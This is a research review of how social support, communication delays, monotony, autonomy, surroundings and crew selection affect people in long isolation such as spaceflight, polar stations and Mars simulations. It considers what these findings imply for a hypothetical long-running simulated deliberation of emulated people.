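Crewmates and relatives may also help with different problems. In a 1985 review of research on stress, the psychologists Sheldon Cohen and Thomas Wills concluded that support works best when its source matches the problem, which is called the matching hypothesis. Dev and colleagues apply it to astronauts. An astronaut who is worried about finishing a task on time will probably get more from talking to another astronaut than to a spouse, while one whose child is having trouble at home will probably get more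 from a relative or close friend.

An episode from the 240-day SIRIUS mission fits the hypothesis. The crew reported trouble with the computer server that provided its psychological support, a practical problem that calls from home could not have solved, and mission control fixed it. The crew's ratings of support from the organisation rose at about that time, and Bell and colleagues think the repair may have been the reason.

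*Workplace Social Support and Behavioral Health Prior to Long-Duration Spaceflight* (Deming and Vasterling, 2017) reviewed studies of professions that have something in common with an astronaut's. Support at work was clearly associated with better behavioural health, especially after stressful events. An employer can provide this support directly or train people to give and accept it, and a crew could still use that training during a mission.

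None of this tests the matching hypothesis in confinement. Bell and colleagues asked people how much support they received from each source, but not what problem they needed it for. A better study would record each problem as it arose, whom the person turned to and whether they felt better afterwards. If the hypothesis holds, even excellent company inside a habitat would be a poor substitute for family when someone is worried about their family.

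### When home is the problem

Contact with home sometimes brings terrible news. The astronaut Daniel Tani's mother died in a road accident while a shuttle delay was keeping him on the space station. A cosmonaut who lost his mother during a mission withdrew from the people around him for a week. Dev and colleagues note that such a death affects everyone on board and is particularly hard on a commander who has to comfort a crewmate while running the mission.

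Less serious problems at home also wear crew members down. One astronaut, whose relative at home was depressed, wrote in a journal of the "struggle trying to prop things up at home from here". Even happy contact can be painful, as it was for another astronaut who watched their family through a camera in the living room and found it both nice and difficult.

Hearing nothing from home would not necessarily be better for crews. According to a former NASA family support officer, astronauts are more relaxed and concentrate better when they believe that someone is taking care of their families. A NASA office helps relatives with practical concerns and prepares them for emergencies. Much of the benefit depends on the family actually being looked after, which the office could do without any conversation with the astronaut, however far away the crew is.

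A 2014 review by Vanhove and colleagues, which Dev and colleagues summarise, found that people in isolated and extreme settings who coped by seeking social support tended to be less resilient. This is puzzling, given the large body of research on the benefits of having support, but there are several possible explanations. People who are already struggling have more reason to ask for help, so seeking it may be a symptom of their difficulties. People who choose to live at a polar station may cope in unusual ways and express less emotion than most. Or a crew may disapprove of displays of emotion, which would leave anyone who asks for comfort worse off.

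The first explanation seems most likely to account for much of the finding, although the review does not settle it. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether they began asking for support before or after their mood declined. Vanhove and colleagues also found that resilience training works when it covers people's sense of having support, among other things, so support itself is unlikely to be the cause of the decline. Scheduling regular calls spares crew members from having to admit they need one.

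Some crews have avoided contact with the people in charge of them. One crew on a Soviet Salyut station shut down communications with mission control for 24 hours, and Antarctic winterers have admitted to misleading their administrators. Vanhove and colleagues thought that such avoidance might be an effective way of coping, but there is no reason to expect that ignoring one's family would have the same effect.

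### What a delay does

An astronaut on a Mars mission might wait 44 minutes for a reply from family. Researchers have mostly studied how delays affect work. Parisi (2024) describes 15 to 20 specialists in mission control's front room who monitor the station and work closely with its crew, backed by further experts. A crew may be in danger if it cannot get quick answers from these people, but being unable to chat with relatives only makes it unhappy, at least at first.

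An early trial in NEEMO, NASA's programme of undersea missions, tested communication delays of 5 and 10 minutes each way. Dev and colleagues report that the delays made it harder for the crew to coordinate with a remote mission control group during emergency exercises. Performance stayed fairly steady at delays of five minutes or more. Once a delay has made conversation impossible, lengthening it may not do much more harm to work, but it may still matter to someone waiting for news of a sick parent.

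*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a trial in which three astronauts in orbit and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, such as cleaning, moving cargo and replacing broken equipment. In four of the tasks, communication was delayed by 50 seconds each way, which NASA's mission managers considered safe. According to Dev and colleagues, early analyses indicated that even this short delay increased stress and frustration and made the teams less efficient, especially when crew and ground depended heavily on each other.

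That is plausible, but the trial was too small to measure the effect well. The weekly cleaning was the only task that took the same form with and without a delay, and cleaning requires little discussion. Participants also left the question about stress and frustration blank on 14 of the 37 questionnaires they returned. Kintz and Palinkas had planned to use standard scales for stress, mood and social support, but dropped them because the Astronaut Office doubted that astronauts would want to answer in that format.

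The trial did not delay personal calls, because mission managers and the Astronaut Office had concerns about doing so. In interviews afterwards, though, the astronauts suggested including calls with family and friends in future studies. One wanted the delay kept in place for a whole day, to see how small hold-ups accumulated.

HERA has since come closer to a test of family contact. In its fifth campaign, messages to and from mission control took up to five minutes each way, but family calls remained live. In the sixth, family calls were delayed too. Bell and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether family support suffered, and the campaigns also differed in privacy, which was lower in the fifth, and autonomy, which was higher in the sixth. Across all the missions for which they had separate ratings, a five-minute delay was associated with a drop of about 0.9 points in support. That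 is very small on a scale with a 36-point range, but it is an average over all four sources, and many participants never had delayed family calls.

Training may make communication delays easier to live with. In NEEMO and HERA trials, crews not trained in a set of rules for delayed communication reported fewer and less effective exchanges than trained crews. The untrained crews blamed a loss of shared perspective and poor awareness of timing. Families could presumably learn similar habits, such as answering several questions in one message and saying which message they are replying to. NASA is funding studies of how delays like those on the Moon and Mars affect contact with family and friends, which should show whether such habits are enough.

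Gushin and colleagues report that the Mars-500 volunteers, who also lived with communication delays, followed mission control's advice less and less and sometimes became aggressive towards it. They wanted less guidance but needed more psychological support. These changes cannot all be confidently attributed to the delay, because the crew gained autonomy at the same time and the two effects are difficult to separate, as Karasinski (2025) notes in a review of delay studies.

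### Meeting in a virtual world

ANSIBLE, short for "A Network of Social Interactions for Bilateral Life Enhancement", is a virtual world where crew members and their relatives can keep in touch when they cannot talk live. Computer-controlled characters help them exchange messages, so they do not have to be present at the same time. The ANSIBLE trial began in August 2015 at HI-SEAS, the dome on Mauna Loa, with a crew of six who were staying for a year. Dev and colleagues mistakenly say that a 12-month trial took place in Mars-500, which ended in 2011.

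The system's developers compared the crew's first five months with those of an earlier HI-SEAS crew, also of six people, who had lived there without ANSIBLE. Everyone regularly rated how close they felt to family and friends and how satisfied they were with these relationships. From each person's first rating, closeness rose by an average of 1.5 points in the ANSIBLE crew and fell by 0.5 in the other, while satisfaction rose by 3.1 points in the ANSIBLE crew and fell by 1.3 in the other. Both differences were statistically significant. Feelings about crewmates did not differ between the crews, as one would expect of a tool for keeping in touch with home. Stress rose by 6.7 points in the earlier crew and hardly at all in the ANSIBLE crew, but this difference was not quite significant.

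The timing of the ratings may have inflated the results. The ANSIBLE crew gave the ratings used in the comparison right after spending 20 to 30 minutes in the virtual world, when family and friends were probably on their minds. The earlier crew gave theirs without such a session. The trial on the US Navy warship had much the same weakness. The developers also collected ratings from the ANSIBLE crew before each session, and comparing those with the earlier crew's would have been a fairer test of whether the closeness lasted.

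There were also only two crews, and nobody assigned people to them at random, so one crew may have had easier family lives or a better year. The statistical test for closeness treated the data as roughly 110 independent observations, although they came from 12 people, so the result is probably less certain than the test indicated.

Some isolated people have managed with much less technology. The Mars-500 volunteers grew flowers in their greenhouse and sent home photographs of them as gifts, which prompted one volunteer to order real flowers for his spouse.

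## Do varied work, autonomy and better surroundings reduce monotony?

Crews spend far more time working, eating and looking at the same walls than talking to people at home. Isolated people often complain of monotony, and Dev and colleagues link a lack of variety in company, leisure and surroundings to boredom, conflict, poor concentration and sometimes more serious mood disturbances. Crews and space agencies have tried to relieve monotony with new tasks, more freedom, plants, better food and changing light. Which of these is worth trying depends on what is making people bored.

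### What bores a crew

Isolated crews sometimes have too little to see, hear and do. In *Living on the edge*, a set of interviews with people who had lived in extreme places, one interviewee compared the Antarctic landscape to a white sheet of paper. People who had stayed at simulated Mars bases missed colours other than red. The obvious remedy is to provide new sights, sounds and pastimes.

Repetitive tasks can bore people even in interesting surroundings. Someone changing an air filter for the fiftieth time already knows that the crew needs clean air, so sharing out the chore or automating it would help more than explaining why it matters. Dev and colleagues note that monotonous work is especially stressful when it also demands constant alertness because a mistake could be serious.

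Even new work can seem pointless. An astronaut given an unfamiliar experiment with no explanation has variety but little reason to care about the result. One astronaut wrote in a journal that "busy work" made them miss home more. A good explanation might solve this problem, as might dropping the task, but a livelier habitat would not.

These causes are hard to tell apart in practice, as the 520-day Mars-500 mission illustrates. One of the six volunteers, later the first author of *During the Long Way to Mars*, kept a log. He describes two or three months of enthusiasm, followed by low mood, inertia and monotony. Spirits generally improved as the simulated Mars landing approached, about halfway through. The landing brought mock spacewalks, a robot to drive and other new tasks, especially for the three men who took part in it. Afterwards nothing new happened and the monotony returned. The thought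 that almost half the mission remained made it hard to sleep well.

The improvement may have come from the landing itself rather than the new tasks, because the landing was the purpose of the mission and the crew had looked forward to it for months. Even a dull job might have raised morale just as much if it had been part of the landing. Comparing the three men who landed with the three who did not would help a little, although only a very large difference would be detectable in groups of three.

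### Work that seems worth doing

Norman Thagard, the first American astronaut on the Russian space station Mir, considered being "meaningfully busy" the most important psychological factor on a long flight. Research gives his view some support. Dev and colleagues cite several studies of polar expeditions and submarine missions that linked meaningful work to better health and performance. They also describe a preliminary analysis that Landon and colleagues presented in 2024. In it, people in HERA and Antarctica functioned better psychologically when they rated their tasks as more meaningful.

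This evidence is observational, so it does not establish that meaningful work keeps people well. People in good spirits may find a task worthwhile that would seem futile to them in a bad week. Jobs also differ in other ways. A scientist at a polar station may have more interesting work than a mechanic, but perhaps also more freedom and a clearer benefit to their career. Researchers could get better evidence by giving several crews the same tasks, explaining the purpose of a random half of the tasks, and comparing how each person felt after the explained and unexplained ones.

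Britt, Sytine and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing the Meaningfulness of Work for Astronauts*, asked nine people with experience of space missions or similar settings what makes an astronaut's work meaningful. Only two were former astronauts, and the others included a crew psychologist, a flight director and an Antarctic explorer. Seven mentioned solving problems or fixing things, and seven mentioned contributing to the mission. Six said that variety made tasks more meaningful, and six said the same about having control over one's schedule or methods.

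When asked what takes meaning away, six of the nine mentioned poor communication or explanation about tasks and experiments, while three mentioned repeated maintenance. This suggests that pointless work may be a bigger problem than repetitive work, but nine people's answers to an open question are weak evidence for ranking the two. Three also complained of false or vague praise. Mission controllers often praise crews profusely and avoid criticising them. Dev and colleagues say this can annoy astronauts and may undermine their trust.

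Britt and colleagues did not test any remedies, but their interviewees suggested many. Four wanted crews to do some of their training on the way to Mars, when they would have time for it and would soon use what they learned. Four recommended hobbies or personal experiments, and one suggested hiding small surprises among the equipment. These ideas address a problem that grows with the length of a mission, since planners of long flights have to worry about crews having too little work, as well as about the limit on safe workload that concerns planners of short ones.

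A simulated deliberator would have plenty to do, and the question of what humanity should value is important. But the work might show no progress for years, and nobody outside could say whether an answer was right. Four of the people Britt and colleagues interviewed thought that specific feedback and recognition made an astronaut's tasks more meaningful. If deliberators need the same, it might help to divide their question into smaller ones they could finish, and to give them colleagues who would criticise their work honestly.

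### Who sets the schedule

Boredom is harder to bear when people can do nothing about it. In Nautilus' *Stress on Simulated Mars Was Not What I Expected*, a crew member describes how oppressive a daily pattern can become when nobody inside can change it. Over a hundred days, most of the crew had at times felt restless, bored or slightly trapped. The Russian space programme calls the resulting low mood "asthenia", meaning "without strength".

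Astronauts have wanted more control over their work since the first American flights, when they lobbied to pilot their spacecraft instead of travelling as passengers. The best-known dispute took place in 1974 on Skylab, the first American space station. Dev and colleagues say that the crew stopped work to protest against a lack of control over their schedule, and that they had gone weeks without a day of rest and insisted on taking one. The dispute doesn't show whether the crew mainly needed autonomy or rest. Mission control could help an overworked crew by scheduling a day off, but a crew that resented being managed might object even to a light schedule. Letting a crew plan its own week could provide both autonomy and rest.

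*High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) tested autonomy in the pilot for the 520-day mission. Six men, four Russians and two other Europeans, lived in the sealed Moscow habitat. For the first ten weeks, mission control planned their work and talked to them live. For the last five weeks, the crew planned and revised its own schedule. The crew and 18 people in the simulated mission control completed questionnaires every week.

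When the crew had more autonomy, they reported better mood and more self-direction, and they still achieved the mission's goals. But mission control reported more anxiety and more confusion about its role.

The crew averages did not show that the Russians and the two non-Russian Europeans responded differently. As autonomy increased, the two Europeans' mood worsened, while the Russians' mood stayed the same or slightly improved. Scores on all four measures of work performance fell among the two Europeans and rose among the Russians. Dev and colleagues report the opposite for mood, saying that European crew members felt worse when autonomy was low. The experimenters' own summary contradicts them, so the mission does not support the idea that Europeans in particular need autonomy.

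The experiment provides little support for any other conclusion about nationality, because two men's moods could have worsened for many reasons. It can't isolate the effect of autonomy either. When mission control gave the crew control of their schedule, it also began delaying its messages, by 40 minutes according to Kanas and colleagues' 2010 conference abstract, so the crew lost live conversation at the same time. They were also approaching the end of their stay, and may not have been under much strain anyway. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, which compares several long stays, notes that the 105-day mission did not alter its volunteers' reported stress, stress hormones or sleep. A trial that repeatedly switched several crews between high and low autonomy, with the same communication delay throughout, would be much more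 informative.

Some researchers believe that a crew becomes psychologically detached from people on Earth as it gains autonomy and can no longer see the planet. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* links this idea to communication studies in Mars-500 and warns that a detached crew may resist mission control's advice. It also cites a concern that detachment can lead to groupthink, in which members of a close group agree too readily and stop looking for mistakes. Groupthink could defeat the purpose of a group assembled to deliberate.

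In Christiano's proposal, nobody outside sets the deliberator's schedule, which is more freedom than any of these crews had. Heinicke, Dunn and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution of Crew Work Routines in Autonomous, Long-Duration Mars Simulation Missions* that HI-SEAS crews typically organise their own time, but around assigned research tasks. Three of Britt and colleagues' interviewees recommended keeping crews on a schedule, with some structure especially desirable when there is a lot of spare time. A deliberator with a hundred years to fill might want a timetable, and could have one without losing autonomy if it was free to change the timetable.

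### Plants, windows and a door that closes

Plants give a crew something that changes from day to day and needs attention. The Mars-500 volunteers relaxed in their greenhouse and gave one another flowers from it. The astronaut Scott Kelly, who spent nearly a year on the International Space Station, looked after struggling zinnias there. He later wrote that once they became his personal project, it was "incredibly important" to him that they did well.

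During the zinnia experiment, the ground team stopped prescribing each step. It gave the crew a plant care guide, answered questions, and let the astronauts decide what the plants needed. Kelly thus gained a meaningful job and some autonomy as well as plants to look at, and the job and autonomy may have mattered more than the flowers. Later crews have had similar freedom, and one astronaut, Peggy Whitson, invented a new way to water plants when the equipment failed.

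In preliminary findings from a study on the space station, Dev and colleagues report that tending crops pleases several senses and makes astronauts feel more connected to Earth and to one another. They also warn that a crew that has invested a lot in its plants could suffer if the plants died. A designer could prevent virtual plants from dying, but people might care less about plants that would thrive whatever they did.

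The broader case for plants in spacecraft rests mostly on studies of people who were free to leave the building. Neilson, Craig and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Biophilia Hypothesis Be Applied to Long-Duration Human Space Flight?*, found little research on the benefits of nature in spaceflight, and based their recommendations on studies done on Earth. Some of these studies found that indoor plants improved attention. But someone who sees the same plants every day for three years might stop noticing them, much as people at Alert lost interest in virtual nature.

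A window offers more variety, at least in orbit. Astronauts take huge numbers of photographs of Earth without being asked. This is better evidence of what they enjoy than a favourable questionnaire answer, because free time on the space station is scarce. It doesn't show how they would fare without the view, which a crew bound for Mars will lose.

Privacy lets people choose when to have company, though it adds no variety. At a 2015 workshop, Whitson said the most important feature of a habitat was private space, such as an individual sleeping area. Astronauts rarely mention privacy in their journals, perhaps because the station already provides enough. NASA requires private quarters on missions longer than 30 days, based on the consensus of its Astronaut Office. Researchers are now studying what happens when HERA crews lose their private sleeping quarters, which should provide firmer evidence.

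Crews also improve their surroundings themselves. Although nobody had planned it, the Mars-500 volunteers occasionally redecorated their habitat and made presents for one another out of standard supplies. This suggests that a designer should leave some of a virtual environment unfinished, so that its occupants have a reason and the means to change it.

Crews can be unhappy and find their work monotonous even in lush surroundings. Between 1991 and 1993, eight people spent two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed ecosystem in Arizona covering more than a hectare. They had varied scenery, television, radio and daily contact with outsiders through a window. Within six months they had split into two factions. They described their daily tasks as monotonous, and soon after the halfway point some reported depression severe enough to interfere with their work. Dev and colleagues partly blame poor selection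 and preparation, and add that heavy publicity may have made matters worse.

### Food, light and exercise

Meals are one of the few pleasures a crew can look forward to several times a day. They also take up a lot of room, so NASA's food scientists developed dense bars that could reduce the mass of a mission's food by up to 10 per cent. Sirmons and colleagues (2020) studied crews who replaced one meal a day with a bar. According to Dev and colleagues, the crews ate too little, they lost weight, and their mood tended to suffer. *Initiating Sensory Science Research in Space Conditions*, a review of research on taste and smell, reports that repetitive meals in HERA made people less satisfied and more stressed. It also cites a study at another simulated Mars base where cooking or having meals made to order improved morale.

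Repetition may not fully explain the low mood. Eating too little can make people tense, depressed and angry within days, even if the food is varied. Bars may also give people less reason to sit down together, and astronauts mention shared meals in their journals perhaps more often than any other way of keeping a crew close. An experiment in which people ate enough calories from bars in many flavours would help separate the effects of hunger and boredom.

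People may also take longer to tire of a menu than most studies last. Food for a Mars mission would have to remain appealing, nutritious and safe for three to five years, according to *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* (2026). The 240-day SIRIUS-21 mission in Moscow included a study of how repeatedly eating the same foods affected people's preferences and whether they tired of the menu. NASA's CHAPEA missions, which keep four people in a simulated Mars base for about a year, are also long enough to study this.

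Light helps set the body clock, which governs when people feel sleepy or alert. The space station's original lamps were too dim to do this well, so in 2016 NASA began replacing them with brighter ones that can imitate the change from day to night. *The effect of a dynamic lighting schedule on neurobehavioral performance* (Grant and colleagues, 2024) reports that during 45-day missions in HERA, crew members whose lighting varied over the day had fewer lapses of attention on the psychomotor vigilance test than those under standard lighting. In a related study by Rahman and colleagues, crew members under varying light also did better on tests of executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and resist distraction.

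These results are encouraging because they concern thinking as well as mood. However, the crews were short of sleep. Each week, the schedule allowed them eight hours in bed on two nights and five hours on the other five, and they could not nap. Changing light may help well-rested people less. The campaign also had only five four-person missions, and Hurricane Harvey cut one short. *Impact of diet on human nutrition, immune response, gut microbiome, and cognition* describes a diet study that used four of the same missions. With so few crews, it is hard to attribute a difference between them to one cause. The results also do not establish that changing light makes confinement less boring.

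There is good evidence that exercise reduces depression and anxiety outside confinement, particularly in people with mild symptoms. The evidence in confinement is thinner. Abeln and colleagues (2015) found that physically active people had steadier moods than their less active crewmates during eight months in Antarctica. Exercise may have steadied their moods, but people also tend to stop exercising when they feel low. The 105-day Moscow crew showed a similar benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

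Evidence on whether exercise improves thinking is mixed. Abeln and colleagues found no immediate cognitive benefit from exercise, while the Mars-500 crew did better on cognitive tests in connection with active running. In early 2025, researchers were still analysing exercise data from SIRIUS-21 and HERA that could help explain the difference. The type of exercise may matter. In a preliminary study, people enjoyed alternating bursts of effort and recovery more than exercising at a steady pace, but a virtual exercise partner did not motivate them.

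### Comparisons and crew reports

The best evidence for combining several remedies comes from a single simulated Mir crew, whose mood improved after extra supplies arrived. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* notes that researchers have tested individual countermeasures in space but have not yet put into practice a programme covering diet, exercise, sleep, stress and social contact. The table separates remedies that researchers have studied with some kind of comparison from those for which the evidence is what crews say and do.

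| Remedy | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changing light | Crew members under changing or standard light | Few crews, all short of sleep |
| Varied food | Food bars in place of a daily meal | People also ate too little |
| Crew autonomy | One crew with low, then high autonomy | Communication delay began at the same time |
| Extra supplies | One crew before and after a delivery | Several benefits arrived together |
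| Exercise | More and less active people in one winter | Low mood may reduce activity |
| Meaningful work | Tasks that people rated higher or lower | Good mood may raise the ratings |
| Task variety | None; interviews | Nobody tested a remedy |
| Plants, window views and private quarters | None in long confinement; journals, interviews and observation | No similar crew went without them |

The studies of changing light and of food bars come closest to proper experiments, but both measures work at least partly through the body, and a designer could give an emulation a body that was never hungry or short of sleep. Work that seems worth doing and control over one's time are more likely to matter to someone whose only work is thinking, but the evidence for them is weaker. A designer would still have good reason to provide both, since crews have asked for them for decades and a deliberator could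 always choose a stricter routine.

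## Does choosing the right crew prevent trouble?

A space agency can avoid some problems by not sending the people most likely to have them. Dev and colleagues call selection "possibly the single most important countermeasure". It comes before all the others, and they think astronauts' intelligence and education probably help them keep performing under stress and fatigue. Selection very likely does some good, but the evidence for ranking it as the most important countermeasure is weak because agencies don't know how the people they rejected would have coped.

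### Screening out and choosing in

NASA has screened applicants for mental illness since 1959. It also judges which healthy applicants would best suit the work and the crew. In *NASA's Behavioral Health and Performance Services for Long Duration Human Spaceflight Missions*, Gary Beven, NASA's chief of aerospace psychiatry, describes how both steps worked in the 2021 round. More than 12,000 people applied and 2,689 met the basic requirements. NASA interviewed 120, invited 30 back and chose ten.

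Applicants spent about six hours on tests of personality, cognition and judgement. Psychologists then watched the 30 finalists work alone under time pressure and in demanding team exercises, and the finalists rated one another. Finally, a psychologist and a psychiatrist interviewed each finalist for three and a half hours. The psychiatrist reported any disorder to a medical board. Historically, NASA has disqualified about 2 per cent on psychiatric grounds. The psychologist gave the selection board a suitability rating, which was only advisory.

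The rating covered six competencies: self-regulation, resilience, teamwork, living in a small group, solving operational problems, and both leading and following. In 1999, NASA first analyzed what long missions demand of people. It revised the analysis in 2014 for missions beyond Earth orbit and in 2020 for missions to the Moon.

*Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation* (Landon, 2022) reports how astronauts rated 18 competencies for the 2014 revision. For six months near Earth, they ranked teamwork first and small-group living thirteenth. For a deep-space mission of up to three years, they ranked self-care first, small-group living third and teamwork sixth, although all three scored higher than for the short mission. If the pattern continued over still longer stays, self-care and small-group living would matter even more for a deliberator. However,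 these ratings are opinions, and nobody has flown a deep-space mission of this kind.

Exercises can test some of these qualities more directly than interviews can. Japan's space agency has watched applicants live and work together for a week in an isolation facility. A week is long enough to identify people who are very hard to live with from the start, but probably not those who become so after several months.

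### How often selected people fall ill

There are too few astronauts to give a useful rate of mental disorder, so the best figures come from Antarctica, where many national programmes screen their winter crews. Dev and colleagues collect most of the figures below. The Korean figure comes from *Mood and Sleep Status and Mental Disorders During Prolonged Winter-Over Residence*, in which psychiatrists interviewed 88 crew members before departure and twice during their stay.

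| Winterers | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McMurdo and South Pole, 1994–1997 | 5.2% | Any psychiatric disorder over a winter |
| McMurdo, in a 2007 review | 6.4% | Any mental disorder |
| Three Australian stations | 4.5% | Any mental disorder |
| South Pole, 1994–2005 | 2.0% | Depression treated with medication |
| Two Korean stations, 2017–2020 | 8.0% | Any disorder, including insomnia, in early winter |

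The Korean rate may be higher partly because psychiatrists went looking for disorders. A clinic's records miss anyone who stays away.

The first row comes from Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues (2004), in *Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica*. Dev and colleagues describe another figure from that study, 12.5 per cent, in two ways. In their text it is the share of crew members who came to the clinic with a disorder, but in a table it is the share of psychiatric consultations that led to a diagnosis. *Living on the edge* also treats it as a share of personnel. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rate of 5.2 per cent for the winter, but both figures could be right if the 12.5 per cent is a share of consultations.

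One in twenty is the safer estimate of the share of people affected, because other sources support the lower figure. *On the Ice*, Palinkas's summary of four decades of Antarctic research, reports that about 5 per cent of winterers have a disorder serious enough to need clinical attention. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a study of Japanese winterers, also gives 5.2 per cent as a share of members.

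Milder trouble is much more common. When researchers interviewed winterers at McMurdo in 1989, 64 per cent reported problems with sleep, 62 per cent had felt depressed, and about half had found it hard to concentrate or remember things. All of them had passed a psychiatric screening. Their symptoms mostly did not seriously impair their work, but poor concentration might affect a deliberator's work more than a mechanic's.

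Screening has not prevented all trouble in spaceflight. NASA has had no behavioural emergency in orbit, but Beven lists three Soviet missions to the Salyut stations that ended early partly for psychological reasons.

### Why low rates prove little

Dev and colleagues note that the Antarctic rates seem lower than the 9.5 per cent they give for the general public, and that selection could explain the difference. Palinkas, by contrast, describes his 5 per cent as no higher than might be expected in the American population. How the rates compare depends on what each survey counts. A survey of the public may include people who have been ill for years, whom a polar programme would have turned away. Excluding them would lower the rate among crews, so a lower rate is weak evidence that screeners can tell which healthy people will fall ill under strain.

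Volunteers also select themselves. Someone who dreads confinement is unlikely to apply for a winter at the South Pole, and someone with a psychiatric diagnosis may not apply if they expect to be rejected. A station could therefore have a low rate of psychiatric disorder even if its screeners chose at random from the applicants.

The screening interview itself may contribute little. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who pass go on to develop a disorder, as in Antarctica, and that all of the 2 per cent whom NASA disqualifies would have done so too. Sending everybody would then raise the rate only to about 7 per cent. The true benefit would probably be smaller, since some of the disqualified would have coped. This estimate leaves out the people whom the rules discourage from applying, and any benefit of choosing the most suitable finalists.

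Screening for severe illness is still worthwhile, because one case can affect everyone at a small station. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a man with schizophrenia became disruptive while wintering at a station of about 40 people, and the others had to confine him for a long time before he could leave.

Screeners also miss things. Applicants have good reason to hide symptoms that would disqualify them, and serving astronauts sometimes do the same to protect their chances of flying. An interview may not uncover past trauma or a family history of illness. Even a completely honest history would not be enough, since many people who cope badly at polar stations have never had a mental disorder, as Palinkas told the University of Southern California. NASA has interviewed its astronauts every year since 2008 because tests taken at selection become less predictive over time.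 Designers therefore could not rely on one good interview to predict how a deliberator would cope over a hundred years.

The contrast between McMurdo and the South Pole may be evidence that selection helps. The South Pole is colder, higher and more isolated, yet everyone with depression in the 2004 study was at McMurdo. Dev and colleagues suggest that the South Pole's selection criteria may be the reason. In a later study, McMurdo's winterers also reported more distress than the South Pole's at the first measurement, which suggests that the two groups differed from the start.

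Another explanation is that McMurdo had about four times as many winterers around 2000, so it should have more cases even if the risk is the same. The South Pole's medical records from 1994 to 2005 also show about one case of depression needing medication per winter. The South Pole, as the harsher posting, may also attract people who enjoy hardship. In *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues found that men at harsher stations had slightly fewer complaints about mood, and they argue that some people benefit from a severe challenge. However, the correlations were only about 0.15, and all the men had passed the same kind of screening.

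Between 1963 and 1974, the US Navy approved more volunteers than it had places for. Palinkas later compared 328 men who had wintered at small stations with 2,396 who had qualified but gone elsewhere. Over the next five years or so, the winterers had 20 per cent fewer first admissions to hospital. This is reassuring about the after-effects of a winter, but the comparison doesn't test whether screening works, because both groups had passed the screening.

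To test selection fairly, an agency would have to send some people it would normally reject. Sending applicants with a serious illness would be indefensible. But researchers running a simulated mission could accept healthy volunteers regardless of their suitability ratings, keep the ratings sealed until the end, and then check whether the ratings had predicted who struggled.

### How far personality predicts performance

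Psychologists have looked for the right personality for confinement since the first permanent Antarctic stations. In the largest study, Palinkas and colleagues analysed data on 657 men who wintered at eight American stations between 1963 and 1974. Before leaving, the men had answered questionnaires about their personalities and needs. At the end of the winter, their companions and supervisors rated their work, emotional stability, leadership and how easy they were to live with.

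As one might expect, men who expressed more boredom at screening later received lower ratings. More surprisingly, men with a strong need for order seemed less emotionally stable, those with a strong need to achieve were harder to get along with, and those who wanted affection did worse on almost every measure. Palinkas and colleagues think an Antarctic station frustrates these needs because supplies arrive late, equipment breaks, and companions with problems of their own keep their distance.

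If that explanation is right, the people best suited to a polar winter may not be the best suited to simulated deliberation. A virtual environment need not have broken equipment or missing supplies, so a designer would have no reason to avoid tidy, ambitious people. A strong need for affection could still cause difficulties if company were scarce. Choosing only people who need little from others would solve that problem, but it would be an odd way to choose who speaks for humanity's values.

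Palinkas and colleagues conclude that "few, if any, traits" measured beforehand are useful for predicting performance over the winter. They also describe a study of 119 winterers in which depressive symptoms before departure were the only earlier measure that independently predicted depressive symptoms late in the winter.

Studies of astronauts have had mixed results. Landon reviews more than 15 years of data from the Space Shuttle era, which showed that astronauts were generally calm, agreeable and conscientious. None of the five main personality traits was related to how many flights they made, but this is a crude measure because it also depends on managers' decisions and the flights available. Another study found that agreeable astronauts were more effective, both technically and with other people. Space agencies have not released performance data on enough astronauts for much better studies.

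Selecting people for personality makes it look less important than it may be. If an agency accepts only calm people, differences in calmness among them will be small and will explain little about who performs best, an effect statisticians call range restriction. If the correlation between a trait and performance is *r* among all applicants, and selection on the trait reduces the trait's standard deviation to a fraction *u* of its original value, then under the usual assumptions the correlation among those selected is *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). When *r* and *u* are both 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.28. Weak correlations in a selected crew therefore do not prove that the agency was wrong to consider personality, but they do mean that the same tests can't reliably identify which of the people it accepted will struggle.

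All six men in Mars-500 had passed selection, and the crew showed no general rise in depressive symptoms. But one man reported mild to moderate symptoms in 8 of the 74 weeks, which the crew's average would have hidden, and three developed symptoms of confusion.

### Who lives well with whom

A crew of individually suitable people can still get on badly. *Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic*, an early account of the US Navy's screening, ranked the group's structure and composition as the second most important influence on adjustment, after competence at one's job.

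Landon distinguishes surface differences, such as age, sex and nationality, from deeper ones, such as personality, values and attitudes to teamwork. Research on teams in general indicates that the deeper differences affect performance and cohesion more strongly and for longer. Crews seem to do best when their members are emotionally stable, flexible and inclined to work with others. However, Landon warns that such findings may not hold in the same way in isolation.

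Surface differences can still cause trouble when several divide a crew along the same line, which psychologists call a faultline. One American astronaut on Mir differed from his cosmonaut crewmates in nationality, culture and being a guest on their station. He became withdrawn and showed symptoms of depression. A single case can't show that the divide caused his low mood, but it would be sensible to avoid making one person the only outsider.

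Choosing similar people does not entirely remove the risk. A preliminary analysis of Apollo mission transcripts found faultlines even in crews of three white American men, all engineers, who came from regions with different customs. In the same transcripts, crews with stronger faultlines shared information more often when they were in good spirits, so a crew's differences may do less damage if its members have good experiences together.

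At the end of each winter from 1992 to 1994, the crew at the South Pole sorted one another's names into social groups. One year's crew had three cliques of five, named after the places where they spent their free time: the biomedical area, the library and the bar. Another had a single core of 16 people, with 11 others more loosely attached. The third crew had a mixture of the two structures. The crew with cliques reported more tension, depression and anger throughout the winter than the crew with one core.

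This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each pattern occurred in only one crew. A bad manager or a broken heating system could have made one winter worse for everyone.

Landon says that NASA's way of putting crews together "lacks systematic and data-driven rigor". It would be hard to make it rigorous by experience alone, because the 44 active astronauts Beven counts could form 135,751 different crews of four, and only a few crews fly each year. Designers who could test copies of emulations together in different groups would have far more data.

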